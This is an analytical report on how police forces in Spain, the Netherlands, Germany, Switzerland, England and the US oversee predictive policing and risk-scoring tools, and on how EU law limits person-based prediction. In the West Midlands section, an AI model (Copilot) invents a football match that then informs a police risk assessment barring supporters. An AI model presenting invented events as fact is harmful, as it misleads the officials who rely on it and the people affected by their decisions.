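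The officer should then record a short reason for changing a level, or for keeping one that differs from the earlier estimate. Supervisors can use these reasons to find indicators that the form should include. If only officers who disagree with the score have to write a reason, the extra work could discourage overrides, so both choices should require the same amount of writing. Officers should not receive a poor appraisal for an honest disagreement, or have to persuade other units to provide the patrols that a higher level requires.

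None of this shows whether the officers' changes are right. To find out, the force has to compare outcomes for women whose levels officers kept with outcomes for women whose levels they raised. Suppose two forces each assess 1,200 women, and the formula rates 1,000 of them low risk and 200 medium. In both forces, officers raise 50 of the low levels to medium, so both keep 95 per cent of the low levels. The invented figures below show how many women in each group suffer another attack within six months.

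| | Women | Force A | Force B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, kept | 950 | 57 (6%) | 57 (6%) |
| Low, raised to medium | 50 | 9 (18%) | 3 (6%) |
| Medium, kept | 200 | 40 (20%) | 40 (20%) |

The override rates are identical, but only Force A's officers seem to be improving on the risk scores. The women they moved up to medium risk were in about as much danger as the other women at that level. Force B's officers did no better than if they had picked 50 women at random.

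The bottom row is needed because raising a woman's risk level also brings her more protection, which could prevent attacks. The other women at medium risk, 20 per cent of whom suffered another attack, had the same patrols as the 50 whom officers had moved up. Force B could therefore credit the extra patrols with saving those 50 from great danger only if protection worked far better for them than for the others. Fifty cases are also too few for a firm answer, since 9 attacks among 50 women are consistent with a true rate of about 10 to 31 per cent, but Spain has enough cases for a much more precise estimate.

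Force A's officers might still be too deferential to the formula when they leave a level unchanged. To find out, reviewers could read the files of the 57 women who were attacked again at the low level and a random 100 of the 893 who were not. Suppose 20 of the 57 files mention a serious warning sign that the form does not cover, and so do 5 of the 100. Raising the level of every woman with such a sign would then have moved about 65 more women to medium, of whom 20, or 31 per cent, were attacked again. That rate is higher than among the women the formula rated medium, so the officers had recorded good reasons to raise the level but had not acted on them. If the signs were equally common in both sets of files, the officers would have been right to leave the levels alone. The reviewers should not know which women were attacked again, because that knowledge can make almost any remark in a file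 look like a warning.

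## Dutch, German and Swiss forces, where staff edit the forecasts

Staff in some Dutch, German and Swiss forces had far more freedom than Spanish officers, who may raise a computed risk level but not lower it. They deleted and rewrote forecasts, and at one Dutch station they replaced them with their own without telling their managers. Researchers followed this work for years, and their accounts are the strongest evidence against the idea that forecasts end up controlling police work once a force adopts the technology.

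### Who sees the forecast first

The Dutch police developed the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) themselves. In *CAS Crime anticipation system*, a set of slides from the Amsterdam force, Willems presented it as a way to send officers where they would do the most good against burglary, mugging and robbery. Amsterdam had 8,257 home burglaries in 2013 but only 276 robberies, so a model had much more data on burglary to learn from.

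*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes how CAS worked. PredPol inspired its developers, but they built their own version so that the police would not have to share sensitive data with a company. They left out data on individuals to prevent profiling. CAS divided the country into squares 125 metres on a side and used logistic regression, as Shreveport had, to estimate the chance of a crime in each. Of its 47 predictors, 28 concerned crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 described the population, such as the average house price and the number of single-parent households. Squares with a high enough probability appeared in colour on a map.

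Dutch police began using CAS in October 2015, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the official Dutch Algorithm Register. By 2019 it covered the whole country, a world first according to *Predictive policing*, an article on Dutch forecasting tools. Police managers decided where to send patrols, but at the station Waardenburg and colleagues studied, they never really looked at the CAS map. They left it to the intelligence staff, back-office workers who had previously searched databases for officers.

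PRECOBS, short for Pre Crime Observation System, is a commercial product from the Institute for Pattern-Based Forecasting Technology in Oberhausen, Germany. It forecasts burglary using the same pattern as PredPol, in which one burglary raises the risk nearby for a while. PRECOBS issues an alert for an area only after a burglary that its rules treat as a trigger, whereas CAS coloured its map every week regardless of what had happened. An operator sees each PRECOBS alert first and decides whether to pass it on.

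### A cage in Berlin and a colleague in Amsterdam

Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels compared the Amsterdam and Berlin police in 2021 because the two forces had similar tools but worked differently. They interviewed staff at several levels and read policy documents, according to Université Laval's research summary *L'algorithmisation au sein des organisations publiques*.

Berlin's tool, KrimPro, divided the city into 4,500 squares, 400 metres on a side, and scored each one for burglary risk every day. High-risk ratings lasted three days. A central unit sent colour-coded maps to local stations as PDF files. Station staff had no training in the system and could not see how it reached its results, yet they reported strong pressure to follow it, and the force monitored whether they did. Meijer and his co-authors called this an "algorithmic cage", meaning that the software strengthened the control managers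 already had.

In Amsterdam, the CAS map went to intelligence specialists, who could choose which crimes it showed. They combined it with what they knew to write weekly advice for managers and daily briefings for officers. The force insisted that they use CAS and tracked its use, but did not check how closely their advice followed the map. Most interviewees found CAS helpful, though a minority of the specialists thought it added nothing. The researchers called CAS an "algorithmic colleague" that supported professional judgement.

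So the software did not determine how the organisation worked. The forces differed in who received the forecast, whether those people had the expertise to question it, whether they could adjust it, and whether anyone checked that they followed it. Two cities are too few to show which difference mattered most. The forces also had different ideas of what made policing legitimate, which in Berlin was a rational organisation supported by algorithms and in Amsterdam was the quality of the professionals' work. *The algocracy as a new ideal type for government organizations* (Lorenz, Meijer and Schuppan, 2021) uses Berlin as its example of a new kind of public body that automates work previously left to professionals.

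The interviews show that Berlin's officers felt pressed to follow the forecasts, but a record of where their cars went would be stronger evidence of whether they did. Los Angeles commanders also told officers to go to the forecast boxes, yet most visits there lasted less than a minute. The description of CAS as a colleague may fit only a few people in the Amsterdam force, since most never saw it. Patrol officers there got instructions at a briefing, much as patrol officers in Berlin did, and the discretion that Meijer and his co-authors admired belonged mainly to the person who wrote the instructions.

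### The station that stopped using the map

Waardenburg and colleagues studied intelligence staff at one station in a large Dutch city for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing them and did some of their work herself. The researchers also conducted 33 formal interviews, with 8 intelligence staff, 7 data scientists, 13 managers and 5 police officers, and collected 431 documents.

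At first the staff passed on every CAS forecast. To prepare the weekly overview, they selected time slots from a menu 168 times and typed the forecasts into a document. Managers found the list too long and too vague, and ignored it. They wanted to know why a place was at risk, so the staff asked the data scientists which predictors had turned a square red. One staff member said even the top three predictors would help.

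They had good reason to ask why a square was red. A patrol might prevent the next burglary if the cause was past burglaries, but if the square was red because its residents had money, the police would do better to warn them and get them to improve their locks. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables but said the algorithm could not easily show why it had made a particular forecast.

That is a strange answer for a logistic regression, at least as the study describes this one. Such a model simply adds up the contributions of its predictors:

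ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

- p is the probability of a crime in the square, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- Each x is the value of one predictor, such as the number of recent burglaries.
- Each b is the weight the model gives that predictor, and b₀ is a constant.

Anyone with the weights could have worked out how far each predictor pushed a square above the average. Suppose, with invented figures, that the sum for an average square is −5, a probability of 0.7 per cent. Past crimes add 1.8 and population figures add 0.2 in one square, and the amounts are reversed in another. Both squares then come to −3, or 4.7 per cent, and have the same colour, although the first needs a patrol and the second needs better locks. This breakdown would have told the staff what they wanted to know about the forecast, and perhaps kept them interested in it. It would not have revealed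 what causes burglary, because the predictors overlap and only reflect where people had reported crimes before.

Staff looked in the police records for reasons behind the forecasts. They also went over printed forecasts with officers who knew the area and asked about the houses, locks and street lighting. They cut the weekly advice from an average of 28 time slots and 56 locations to five time slots and two locations, and added details that might explain the risk, such as old locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre.

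Managers also urged staff to "dare" to add suspects, and they did. One described adding a suspect's name and photograph to a forecast that had come up for weeks. The developers of CAS had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but staff were adding them to its output. As in Shreveport, people came to use forecasts about places as suggestions about whom to look for.

Burglaries in the station's area then fell by 47 per cent in a year, and the station won a national award for it. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. There was no comparison area, however, and Waardenburg and colleagues pointed out that burglars may have moved on to other kinds of crime. Even if the advice did help, the staff were by then discarding most of CAS's forecasts, so the software was getting credit for their choices.

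The staff who edited the forecasts eventually stopped relying on CAS. The local IT desk built them an Excel tool for labelling and searching past reports, which made no predictions but showed patterns they could explain. They decided what the problem was and sometimes looked at CAS afterwards. "It supports our judgment," one of them said of those checks. The officers in the Dutch experiment on trust had treated advice they already agreed with in the same way.

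The managers did not know how the advice had been produced. The head of the intelligence department argued that they needed a clear recommendation and should not have to think about which tool it came from. By the time the advice reached them, it fitted on one slide that gave no source. Managers usually sent patrols where it suggested, though some of them looked at their phones during the presentation.

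### Who gained from the editing

In this account, the software did not run the station, but the managers were not fully in charge either, because they made decisions without knowing what those decisions were based on. The intelligence staff began as low-status support workers in a job that required no knowledge of policing or technology, and ended up with a seat at the management table. One of them said they had become partners.

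Ferguson saw CompStat move decisions towards whoever controlled the data. Fest et al. (2023) describe a similar shift of decisions across public bodies, from officials who deal with citizens to the professionals who design and run information systems. The Dutch station fits this pattern only partly, because the data scientists who designed its system lost nearly all influence over how the police used it, and the people who gained influence had no part in building it.

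The intelligence office could discard whatever forecasts it liked, but patrol officers seem to have gained no such discretion. One told the researchers that a forecast used to be a hint, and that management hoped officers would drive around the area a bit. Later, officers had to report at the end of a shift that they had been there, even if they had seen nothing.

The bigger problem is that the Dutch station kept no record of whether each patrol had followed CAS, the Excel tool or someone's opinion. Spain's system at least saves the risk level an officer settled on. An auditor who tested CAS for bias would have examined a map that hardly influenced where the station's officers went, and would have missed the names and photographs that might have influenced them.

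### What the edits did to accuracy

Some of the edits probably improved the advice. When a burglary happens while the residents are at work, the report gives a range of possible times, such as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. The staff worked out that CAS was apparently using the start of the range, which would explain why it forecast so many morning burglaries. They told the data scientists, who replied that their method was the only scientifically proven one. The Excel tool used a weighted average of the range, which seems more sensible.

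The staff also deleted burglary forecasts when there had been no burglaries the week before, which was probably a mistake. If a neighbourhood averages one burglary every two weeks, and each is independent of the last, the chance of a week without one is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. The staff would then delete the forecast in about three weeks out of five, although the risk had not changed. Real burglaries do cluster, so a quiet week is some evidence of lower risk, but it is weaker evidence than the staff took it to be. The Los Angeles analysts who competed against PredPol made a similar error when they put their boxes where crimes had just happened.

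The staff compared their own time estimates with those from CAS and preferred theirs because they were "more explainable". They do not seem to have checked which were more often right. They could easily have saved both lists every Monday and counted, a week later, how many reported burglaries each had captured, though patrols would have prevented some of the burglaries on the list that managers followed. Ignoring CAS did no harm if it was no better than an ordinary crime map, but if it was better, the editing made the patrols less well aimed, and the station could not find out without such a check.

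### Confirming alerts in a Swiss back office

PRECOBS operators had a smaller job. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021) draws on three years of field research in Germany and Switzerland, including interviews with police and software developers and observation of their work. The book describes a Monday morning in 2016 in an office beside a Swiss police control room. An officer loads the weekend's burglaries into PRECOBS, which marks areas where it predicts a higher risk of another burglary within 72 hours. He then goes through the alerts one at a time and checks the reports behind them.

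He dismisses one because the break-in looks like the result of trouble in a relationship. He confirms the others, writes a memo for each with a map and recommended measures, and sends the memos to the planning department, which passes them to local stations.

This is a good edit because the operator applied the theory behind the software better than the software could. The risk of a second burglary comes from professionals who return to an area where they have succeeded, and an angry former partner is unlikely to try the house next door. The operator used a detail in the report to remove a likely false positive. But he was only reviewing alerts that PRECOBS had already produced, so this kind of check can't catch a false negative. Spain's rule only lets officers raise a risk level, so they can correct false negatives but not false positives.

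The operator's choices would also be fairly simple to check. The force sends no extra patrols in response to a discarded alert, so it could count how often another burglary followed in those areas within 72 hours. If this happened about as often as in places with no alert, the operator was right to discard the alerts, but a much higher rate would mean he was discarding useful warnings. The force would need to keep the discarded alerts and the reasons for discarding them.

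Egbert and Leese found little use of big data or artificial intelligence in this forecasting. Most of the forecasts came from simple models and limited data, and they only had to be accurate enough to justify sending a patrol. Several departments had to agree to act on a forecast before it affected patrols, so an operator's confirmation was one of many points at which the forecast could lose influence.

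### Officers who doubt the forecasts

*The 'uberization of policing'?* (Sandhu and Fussey, 2020) is a qualitative study of British police organisations that were designing and trying out predictive software. Many officers there were also sceptical of the forecasts, because they understood that errors and biases in the input data would affect them. In a few cases, officers were reluctant to use the forecasts as instructed. The title refers to the hope that an app might direct officers as Uber directs its drivers, but Sandhu and Fussey concluded that officers would go on deciding how far to trust it.

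These were mostly attitudes, and people who tell a researcher they doubt a forecast may still drive to the marked street when a sergeant asks. Only a few expressed reluctance. Patrol records from elsewhere, such as Plainfield's, are better evidence that officers ignore forecasts, though they don't show why. An officer who rejects a forecast because the crime data are biased still has to decide where to go, and may rely on experience shaped by the same policing.

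Police in Baden-Württemberg, in south-west Germany, began testing PRECOBS in and around Stuttgart and Karlsruhe in 2015. Gerstner (2017) evaluated the pilot for a Max Planck Institute. His online survey, which had about 700 participants, showed that the force was divided over predictive policing. In his analysis of the first six months, the effect on burglary was unclear and any reduction appeared moderate. Gerstner (2023) re-examined how far alerts and the police response to them could prevent follow-up burglaries.

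A policy brief from interface, a German think tank, suggests one reason for the division. If a forecast works, no burglary happens, and the officers who sat in the car see no result. The brief concludes that one can do little more than presume a benefit. By contrast, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung, the government of Bavaria, the state's interior minister credited PRECOBS with an important contribution to a favourable trend and announced that the police would buy it, or something similar, for permanent use. Bavaria had tested it in Munich and Middle Franconia from October 2014, using anonymised case records, which raise fewer difficulties under German constitutional law than data on identifiable people.

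### What became of the systems

Police in Zurich and in the cantons of Aargau and Basel-Landschaft once used PRECOBS, as save.ch's *Useful forecasting tool* reported. It is unclear whether any force still uses it, or whether Berlin still uses KrimPro.

The Dutch police have ended CAS, which they began phasing out on 1 December 2025 after an internal evaluation. A newspaper reported that they had done so quietly, and a member of parliament then asked whether the system had ever had clear goals, measurable criteria for success and formal quality standards. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, Van Weel (2026) replied as justice minister that the results of prevention are hard to measure. He wrote that CAS had helped several teams but that its exact operational value was unclear. He added that the criteria set for CAS no longer met the police's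 standards for algorithms, and that fixing the shortcomings would have taken more effort than the benefits justified.

Durham gave a similar reason for dropping its custody tool. Tighter standards made the software too expensive for both forces to keep, and neither announced that it had found the forecasts wrong or unfair. The Dutch police would have struggled to establish the value of CAS in any case, because they would first have needed to know which stations still used it. At national meetings, Waardenburg and colleagues heard intelligence staff from other stations make the same case for replacing its forecasts.

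The minister also assured parliament that CAS dealt only with areas, never with people, and that its data came from crimes reported by citizens and businesses, along with neighbourhood statistics until 2022. The Algorithm Register also lists the number of known suspects living near each square as an input. Whether someone becomes a known suspect depends partly on police work, so CAS was not entirely free of the feedback that using reported crime is supposed to avoid. The minister's assurance about people applied to the map itself, but staff at the station in the study had been attaching names and photographs to it.

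## West Midlands, Santa Cruz and Newark, where outsiders have a say

The Dutch police had already begun to phase out CAS when a member of parliament asked whether it had ever had clear goals. In the English West Midlands, a committee with outside members has put such questions to the police since 2019, often before a tool goes into use. The city council of Santa Cruz, California, went further in 2020 and banned predictive policing. In Newark, New Jersey, residents and city agencies see the risk maps and decide how to respond.

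### A committee without a veto

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham, set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build its own tools. The following year the area's Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC), an elected official who oversees the force, created a data ethics committee to advise on the tools. Its members include lawyers, computer scientists, philosophers, lay people and police from other forces. Its first chair, Marion Oswald, had helped write the ALGO-CARE checklist after studying Durham's custody tool.

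*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes how the committee works. Every three months the lab's data scientists present their projects, with a senior officer when one is needed. The projects range from proposals to tools ready for officers to use. The committee can advise the force to approve, change or reject a project, or it can ask for more information. It can also advise on tools already in use. The PCC's office publishes the minutes and most of the papers, but holds back sensitive material.

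The committee has no budget or powers of its own. The outsiders can object to a project at almost any stage, but the chief constable decides whether it goes ahead.

### The serious violence model

In November 2019 the committee considered a model from the National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office project led by West Midlands Police. The model scored people already known to the police in four force areas. It estimated who would commit a first serious violent offence with a gun or knife in the next two years. According to the project's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the model was nearly ready for use.

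The model was a random forest, like Durham's tool. It counted a person's past offences, the times they had been a victim and their mentions in intelligence reports. It also searched the text of police records for language about guns and knives, and measured how closely each person was linked to people charged with serious violence. The developers left out ethnicity, gender and location.

They reported that 54 per cent of the people flagged in the West Midlands, and 74 per cent in West Yorkshire, had gone on to commit such an offence. This measure is called precision. They had set the cut-off to keep false positives below half, whereas Durham had been more worried about false negatives. But the briefing did not give the number of violent people the model missed, which can't be calculated from precision alone. A model that flags 100 people and is right about 54 has missed 6 offenders if there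 were 60 in all, and 546 if there were 600.

The developers answered every question on Oswald's checklist. They wrote that inaccurate forecasts would have "minimal impact on individual rights", because officers would treat the scores as extra information and an error would most likely misdirect resources. Yet they were still working out what officers and social agencies would do with the scores. A committee member asked whether people who would never have committed violence might be harmed. West Midlands PCC's *Minutes and Advice* (2019) records the reply that the project would set guidelines, with the committee's help, to avoid harmful interventions. The members therefore had to judge an error rate without knowing how an error would affect the person concerned.

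In March 2020 the project team reported back that a coding error in the definition of the training data had made the model "unviable", according to a briefing quoted by Futurism. No officer had used the model's scores. Someone from the lab or the police later told Oswald and colleagues that its true precision was "much, much less" than 54 per cent.

The developers found the error, which the committee could hardly have spotted from a briefing paper with two summary figures. But the members had already argued that 54 per cent was too low, and according to the 2024 study, their concerns were part of the reason the project stopped. It is less clear whether the model would have gone into use without their objections, because the developers had planned more testing anyway.

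After the error was discovered, the committee asked for more information and advised the team to consider whether police data could support this kind of prediction at all. One member pointed out that the team had started looking for a new problem to solve before working out why the old model had failed. The police replied in West Midlands PCC's *Responses and Advice* (2020) that they now meant to build something closer to a tool for supporting existing decisions.

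The same document records a disagreement over another model, designed to find victims of modern slavery. A committee member wanted a firm promise that the police would not share its results with the immigration authorities. The police refused, arguing that a theoretical risk of immigration enforcement was no reason to leave victims unidentified. The committee still advised them to proceed with minor changes. Readers can at least see both the request and the refusal, which is more than Chicago or Pasco County offered.

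In 2021 the project returned with a violent crime tool that contained no predictive modelling, according to the National Data Analytics Solution (2021). But West Midlands Police's *Serious Violence Precursors* (2023) revisited the abandoned model's question, proposing to use police data to find the events that lead a person into serious violence. This time the aim was to help the force meet a new legal duty to prevent such violence.

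### What the advice changed

The 2024 study is the main evidence of the committee's influence. It draws on 26 interviews, ten with committee members, six with police and lab staff, and ten with community representatives. Oswald led the research while chairing the committee, although other researchers did the interviews and analysis, according to Northumbria University.

One clear change came after the committee objected to the use of stop-and-search records in a model that forecasts which known offenders will commit seriously harmful crimes. The lab removed the records of searches in which officers had found nothing. This matters for feedback loops because a fruitless search would otherwise raise someone's score merely because an officer chose to stop them. A police interviewee said the removal had not made the model less accurate. Lab staff also said they now warned colleagues who asked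 for a new tool how the committee was likely to react.

The committee also influenced a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. According to West Midlands PCC's *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, the force changed the chatbot so that it tells callers they are not talking to a person and lets them reach one. The committee, by then renamed a panel, reviewed an algorithm to identify high-risk stalkers and victims. It worried about the number of errors and asked the developers to do more work and come back.

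But neither the minutes nor any other public document systematically records whether the force followed the advice. One member interviewed by the researchers had the impression that the committee made a difference, but couldn't see it. There was also no fixed procedure for bringing a tool back to the committee after officers had started using it, so members often had to judge a forecast without learning what anyone did with it.

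Even the figures they did get could mislead. An evaluation of the offender model covering late 2021 and early 2022 put its accuracy at 92 per cent. It found that the model identified 75 per cent of the people who went on to commit high-harm crime and correctly cleared 93 per cent of those who did not. But only 38 per cent of the people the model flagged went on to commit such crime. This measure, known as precision, was lower than in earlier tests, and the minutes record no comment on the fall.

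In 2020 the committee had asked developers to give their results as numbers of people. The four percentages above imply roughly the following for every 1,000 offenders:

| | Went on to high-harm crime | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 41 | 66 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 880 |

The accuracy figure comes almost entirely from the 880 people the model correctly did not flag, and most of the people it did flag were false positives. Oswald and colleagues suggested that if precision stayed this low, the model might be fit only for identifying people who were unlikely to become more dangerous. A committee member who saw only the "92 per cent" figure could reasonably give different advice from one who saw this table.

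By 2024 the lab wanted to add information about people whom police suspected but had not charged, partly because officers complained that the model missed people. Some members objected that this would undermine the presumption of innocence and might greatly increase the number of people flagged. The two sides were still discussing it when the study came out.

The committee also depends on the quality of records it never sees. In March 2024 it heard that the national data regulator had reprimanded the force. West Midlands PCC's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice* (2024) noted that analytical tools might be assessing people on data partly about someone else, that there was no permanent technical fix, and that nobody could be sure how often this had happened. The briefing on the violence model had reported no significant problems with data quality.

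### What the police objected to

In England a chief constable directs police operations without taking orders from politicians. Some police interviewees thought the committee had begun to interfere in operational decisions. One complained that a discussion of a model involving drones had turned into an argument about whether police should use drones at all, which the chief constable had already decided. Another said that tools the lab had completed were going unused because people were waiting for permission the committee had no authority to give.

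Members replied that they could not judge a tool's effect on people's rights without asking how officers would use it. This answer seems right to me as far as independence goes, since a chief constable can ignore their questions.

 

The complaint about delay is more convincing. If a police force treats the committee's advice as permission it must wait for, projects can be delayed as they would be under a veto, but nobody is accountable for refusing them. The University of Northampton summarised the study as finding that the committee had supported operational policing and not impeded it, though the interviewee whose tools sat idle would presumably disagree.

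Expertise is a problem on both sides. Police thought members sometimes misunderstood their work or made impractical requests, such as adding data the force did not have. The members are volunteers, and those without technical training relied on those who had it. Police staff often changed jobs after about two years, just as they were learning how the review worked. The researchers recommended more time for technical questions and regular attendance by senior officers who could explain what a tool was for.

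### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the ground. The city's Safety Advisory Group, which includes the council, the emergency services and others, had barred them based on a police assessment of the risk of disorder. The police's evidence included a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never happened.

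Chief Constable Craig Guildford repeatedly denied to MPs that his force had used AI. In January 2026 he admitted that Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, had invented the match, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported. In his letter, quoted by The JC, he said that he and an assistant chief constable had learned this only the Friday before. The Home Secretary then said she had lost confidence in him, according to UnHerd (2026).

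It is unclear whether the ethics panel had ever reviewed Copilot. The annual report for 2024/25 does not mention it, but lists only the main reviews. In December 2025 West Midlands Police answered a request for a list of its AI projects by referring to the panel's published papers, and said it had four machine learning models in use. Those papers are a reasonable guide to what the lab has built, but reviews begin with a project presentation, so the papers would miss software that an officer might open on an office computer if nobody had presented it to the panel.

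Reviewing Copilot in general might not have helped much. The panel could have approved it for drafting letters without learning that someone would use it to research football crowds. Checking the claim against a list of past fixtures would have caught the mistake. The Safety Advisory Group also had outside members and, unlike the ethics panel, had real influence over the result, but it relied on the police for its facts.

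The government announced Police.AI, a national centre for AI in policing, in its January 2026 plans for police reform. The centre is meant to develop and test tools for forces across England and Wales, and to support a public register of the tools they use and the checks they have made. Testing a tool once for all forces should ease the shortage of expertise, and the register could show where forces use products like Copilot. But as announced, neither the centre nor the register gives anyone outside the police the power to refuse a tool. Oswald (2023) had urged ministers to make independent review part of how forces develop and buy technology, with proper funding and senior leaders' backing.

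### Votes in Santa Cruz and Oakland

Santa Cruz was one of PredPol's first customers, and its council was the first in the United States to ban predictive policing. The council voted 7–0 on 23 June 2020, according to *First Municipal Ban on Predictive Policing in Santa Cruz*, a statement by the campaign group Oakland Privacy. The ban covers the use of data to predict where crimes may occur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). The ordinance also banned facial recognition.

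According to the wording quoted by the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), which campaigns for such laws, the council can still allow a predictive tool by passing a resolution. It must first find that peer-reviewed research has validated both the technology and its data, and that the tool safeguards everyone's civil rights. The ban therefore places the burden of proof on those who want to use a tool, much like Ben Green's proposal for human oversight.

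The police lost little from the vote, because they had already dropped predictive policing in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief, KQED reported. Mills supported the ban because he thought the practice had put officers in conflict with residents. Santa Cruz shows that a council can ban a tool its police no longer want, but it is much weaker evidence of what a council would do if its chief insisted that a tool was preventing burglaries.

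Oakland's council banned predictive policing in January 2021 by amending an ordinance it had passed in 2018. The ordinance already required a review by a citizens' privacy commission and a public hearing, followed by the council's approval, before the city could acquire surveillance technology. The ban covers forecasts about both places and people, but exempts software that only maps past crime.

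That exemption is sensible, since few people would want to stop police from looking at a map of last month's burglaries, but it limits what the ban can achieve. Ordinary crime maps may direct police to many of the same blocks as predictive software, and they can create feedback loops too. Police in Oakland can still send cars to the same corners again and again, as long as a person makes the prediction.

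The Santa Cruz bans began as part of a broader proposal. According to the Tenth Amendment Center, it would have required a written use policy, a public debate and a council vote before any city agency could acquire or use surveillance technology. The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* contains a model ban for other cities, which a council can pass by itself or as part of a wider surveillance ordinance.

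### Why vote before the purchase

Ferguson's warning is the best argument for voting early, because a force will find it hard to give up a tool once it has organised its patrols around it. Before the purchase, a council can still ask what the tool is for and what would count as failure. If the goal in the written policy is fewer burglaries, the police will find it harder a year later to report minutes in patrol boxes as a success. The council can also demand a trial with some boxes withheld at random.

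Police can fairly object that a hearing takes months, while a crime problem may need attention now. Ordinances of this kind usually let police use unapproved technology temporarily in an emergency. Predictive software is poorly suited to emergencies anyway, because a force needs months of data to know whether it works.

The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Councillors are less likely than the West Midlands panel to notice that a model with 92 per cent accuracy is wrong about most of the people it flags. They hear from the police, campaigners and sometimes the vendor, all of whom have a position to defend. A specialist committee could explain the figures and leave the decision to the councillors, whom voters can remove. Oakland's privacy commission does some of this.

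Operational independence is a weaker objection in an American city than in England, because the police are a city department and the council already controls their budget. Deciding which tools a department may buy is also quite different from telling an officer whom to arrest. But a majority vote carries its own danger, since residents of quiet neighbourhoods might approve a tool that sends extra patrols, stops and searches elsewhere. Santa Cruz's requirement to protect the civil rights of all people is meant to guard against this, but the same councillors decide whether a tool meets it.

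Forecasting can also return as part of another product. A city might approve a platform for searching camera footage and later receive an update that ranks streets by risk. A ban that defines prediction by what the software does would cover the new feature, whatever the vendor calls it, but someone has to notice it. A rule that only requires a vote before purchase would not cover it unless new uses also need approval. Outsiders can't easily tell whether prediction has returned to either city in this way. Neither ban binds county, state or federal agencies, which may share their own results with city police.

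### Newark's maps of risky places

In Newark, outsiders have their say after the forecast is made. The Newark Public Safety Collaborative, which Rutgers University launched in 2018, shares its analysis with residents' groups, businesses and city agencies as well as the police. Together they discuss why crime concentrates in a place and who could address it. If robberies cluster around a dark bus stop, better street lighting may be more useful than another patrol car.

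Much of the analysis uses risk terrain modelling, which the Rutgers criminologists Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy developed. An analyst divides the city into small cells and chooses a type of crime. The software then tests whether that crime is more common near each kind of feature, such as a bar or a vacant building, or where several of them stand close together. It keeps the features that best account for past crime and gives each one a relative risk value. In the simplest case, the score for a cell is

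R = r₁^x₁ × r₂^x₂ × … × rₖ^xₖ

- R is the risk in the cell compared with a cell that has none of the features.
- Each r is the relative risk value of one feature.
- Each x is 1 if the cell is close enough to that feature to count, and 0 if it is not.

Suppose that being near a vacant building multiplies the risk of robbery by 2.5, a late-night shop by 2 and a bus stop by 1.6 (these values are invented). A cell near all three has a score of 2.5 × 2 × 1.6 = 8. If the city demolishes the vacant building, the score falls to 3.2.

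The actual risk may not fall that far. Vacant buildings often stand on streets with other problems, and the 2.5 may partly reflect those problems, which demolition would leave in place. But the score comes with a list of possible reasons, which the intelligence staff at the Dutch station had asked for and never got. People who know the street can say that the shop is well run, or that the trouble comes from an alley the model doesn't include.

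Anyone in the collaborative can reject an explanation or decline to act on it, but they cannot stop the police from patrolling the same cells or make a city department fix a light. The police might object that residents will choose improvements that feel good but prevent little, or that a new street light takes weeks when a patrol could go out tonight. The city can do both, and the light will still be there after the patrol leaves. Sharing maps more widely could also put off shops or buyers if a map labels a block as dangerous.

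There is some good evidence that lighting itself reduces crime. Aaron Chalfin and colleagues ran a randomised trial in New York's public housing in 2016. The city put temporary lighting towers in some developments and not others, and the researchers estimated that the towers reduced serious outdoor crime at night by about a third. All the developments in the trial already had a lot of crime, so the result supports lighting as a response but doesn't show that a risk map is the best way to decide where to put the lights.

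The developers of risk terrain modelling have also tested it with police forces, including Newark's, and reported less crime in some of the places where officers acted on the maps than in similar places elsewhere. But they were evaluating their own method, and the tests mostly concerned what police did. The collaborative itself does not seem to have had a controlled evaluation. Newark was also changing in other ways during these years, with federal oversight of its police and new programmes that sent trained residents to calm disputes, so a citywide fall in crime would be weak evidence that the maps helped. A fairer test would be to list risky places that the partners were willing to improve, start with a randomly chosen half, and compare reported crime in the two halves before work began on the rest.

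## What European and American law requires of the human decision

In Newark, residents can dispute a risk map before anyone acts on it. A driver stopped by police can only complain afterwards, and a court can't weigh a forecast's role in the stop unless it learns that police used one. European law regulates some forecasts directly and limits what officials may do with them. American courts look mainly at whether the officer had a lawful ground for the stop, rather than why the officer was looking for that driver.

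### The European ban on scoring people

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans some person-based prediction. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited selling or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling that person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as behaviour, finances or movements. The Act's preamble gives nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics.

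Almost any automated score of a person counts as profiling, so the scope of the ban depends heavily on the word "solely". The Act makes an exception for systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". If detectives find a man's fingerprint on a forced window, for example, they may use software to help them assess whether he was the burglar. If they have no such fact, and the software picks him out of the whole town because of his age, address and debts, the ban should apply even when a detective reads the result before knocking on his door, because reading it adds no evidence. Similarly, under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines, a system falls outside the ban only if what the force adds to the profile is real and substantial.

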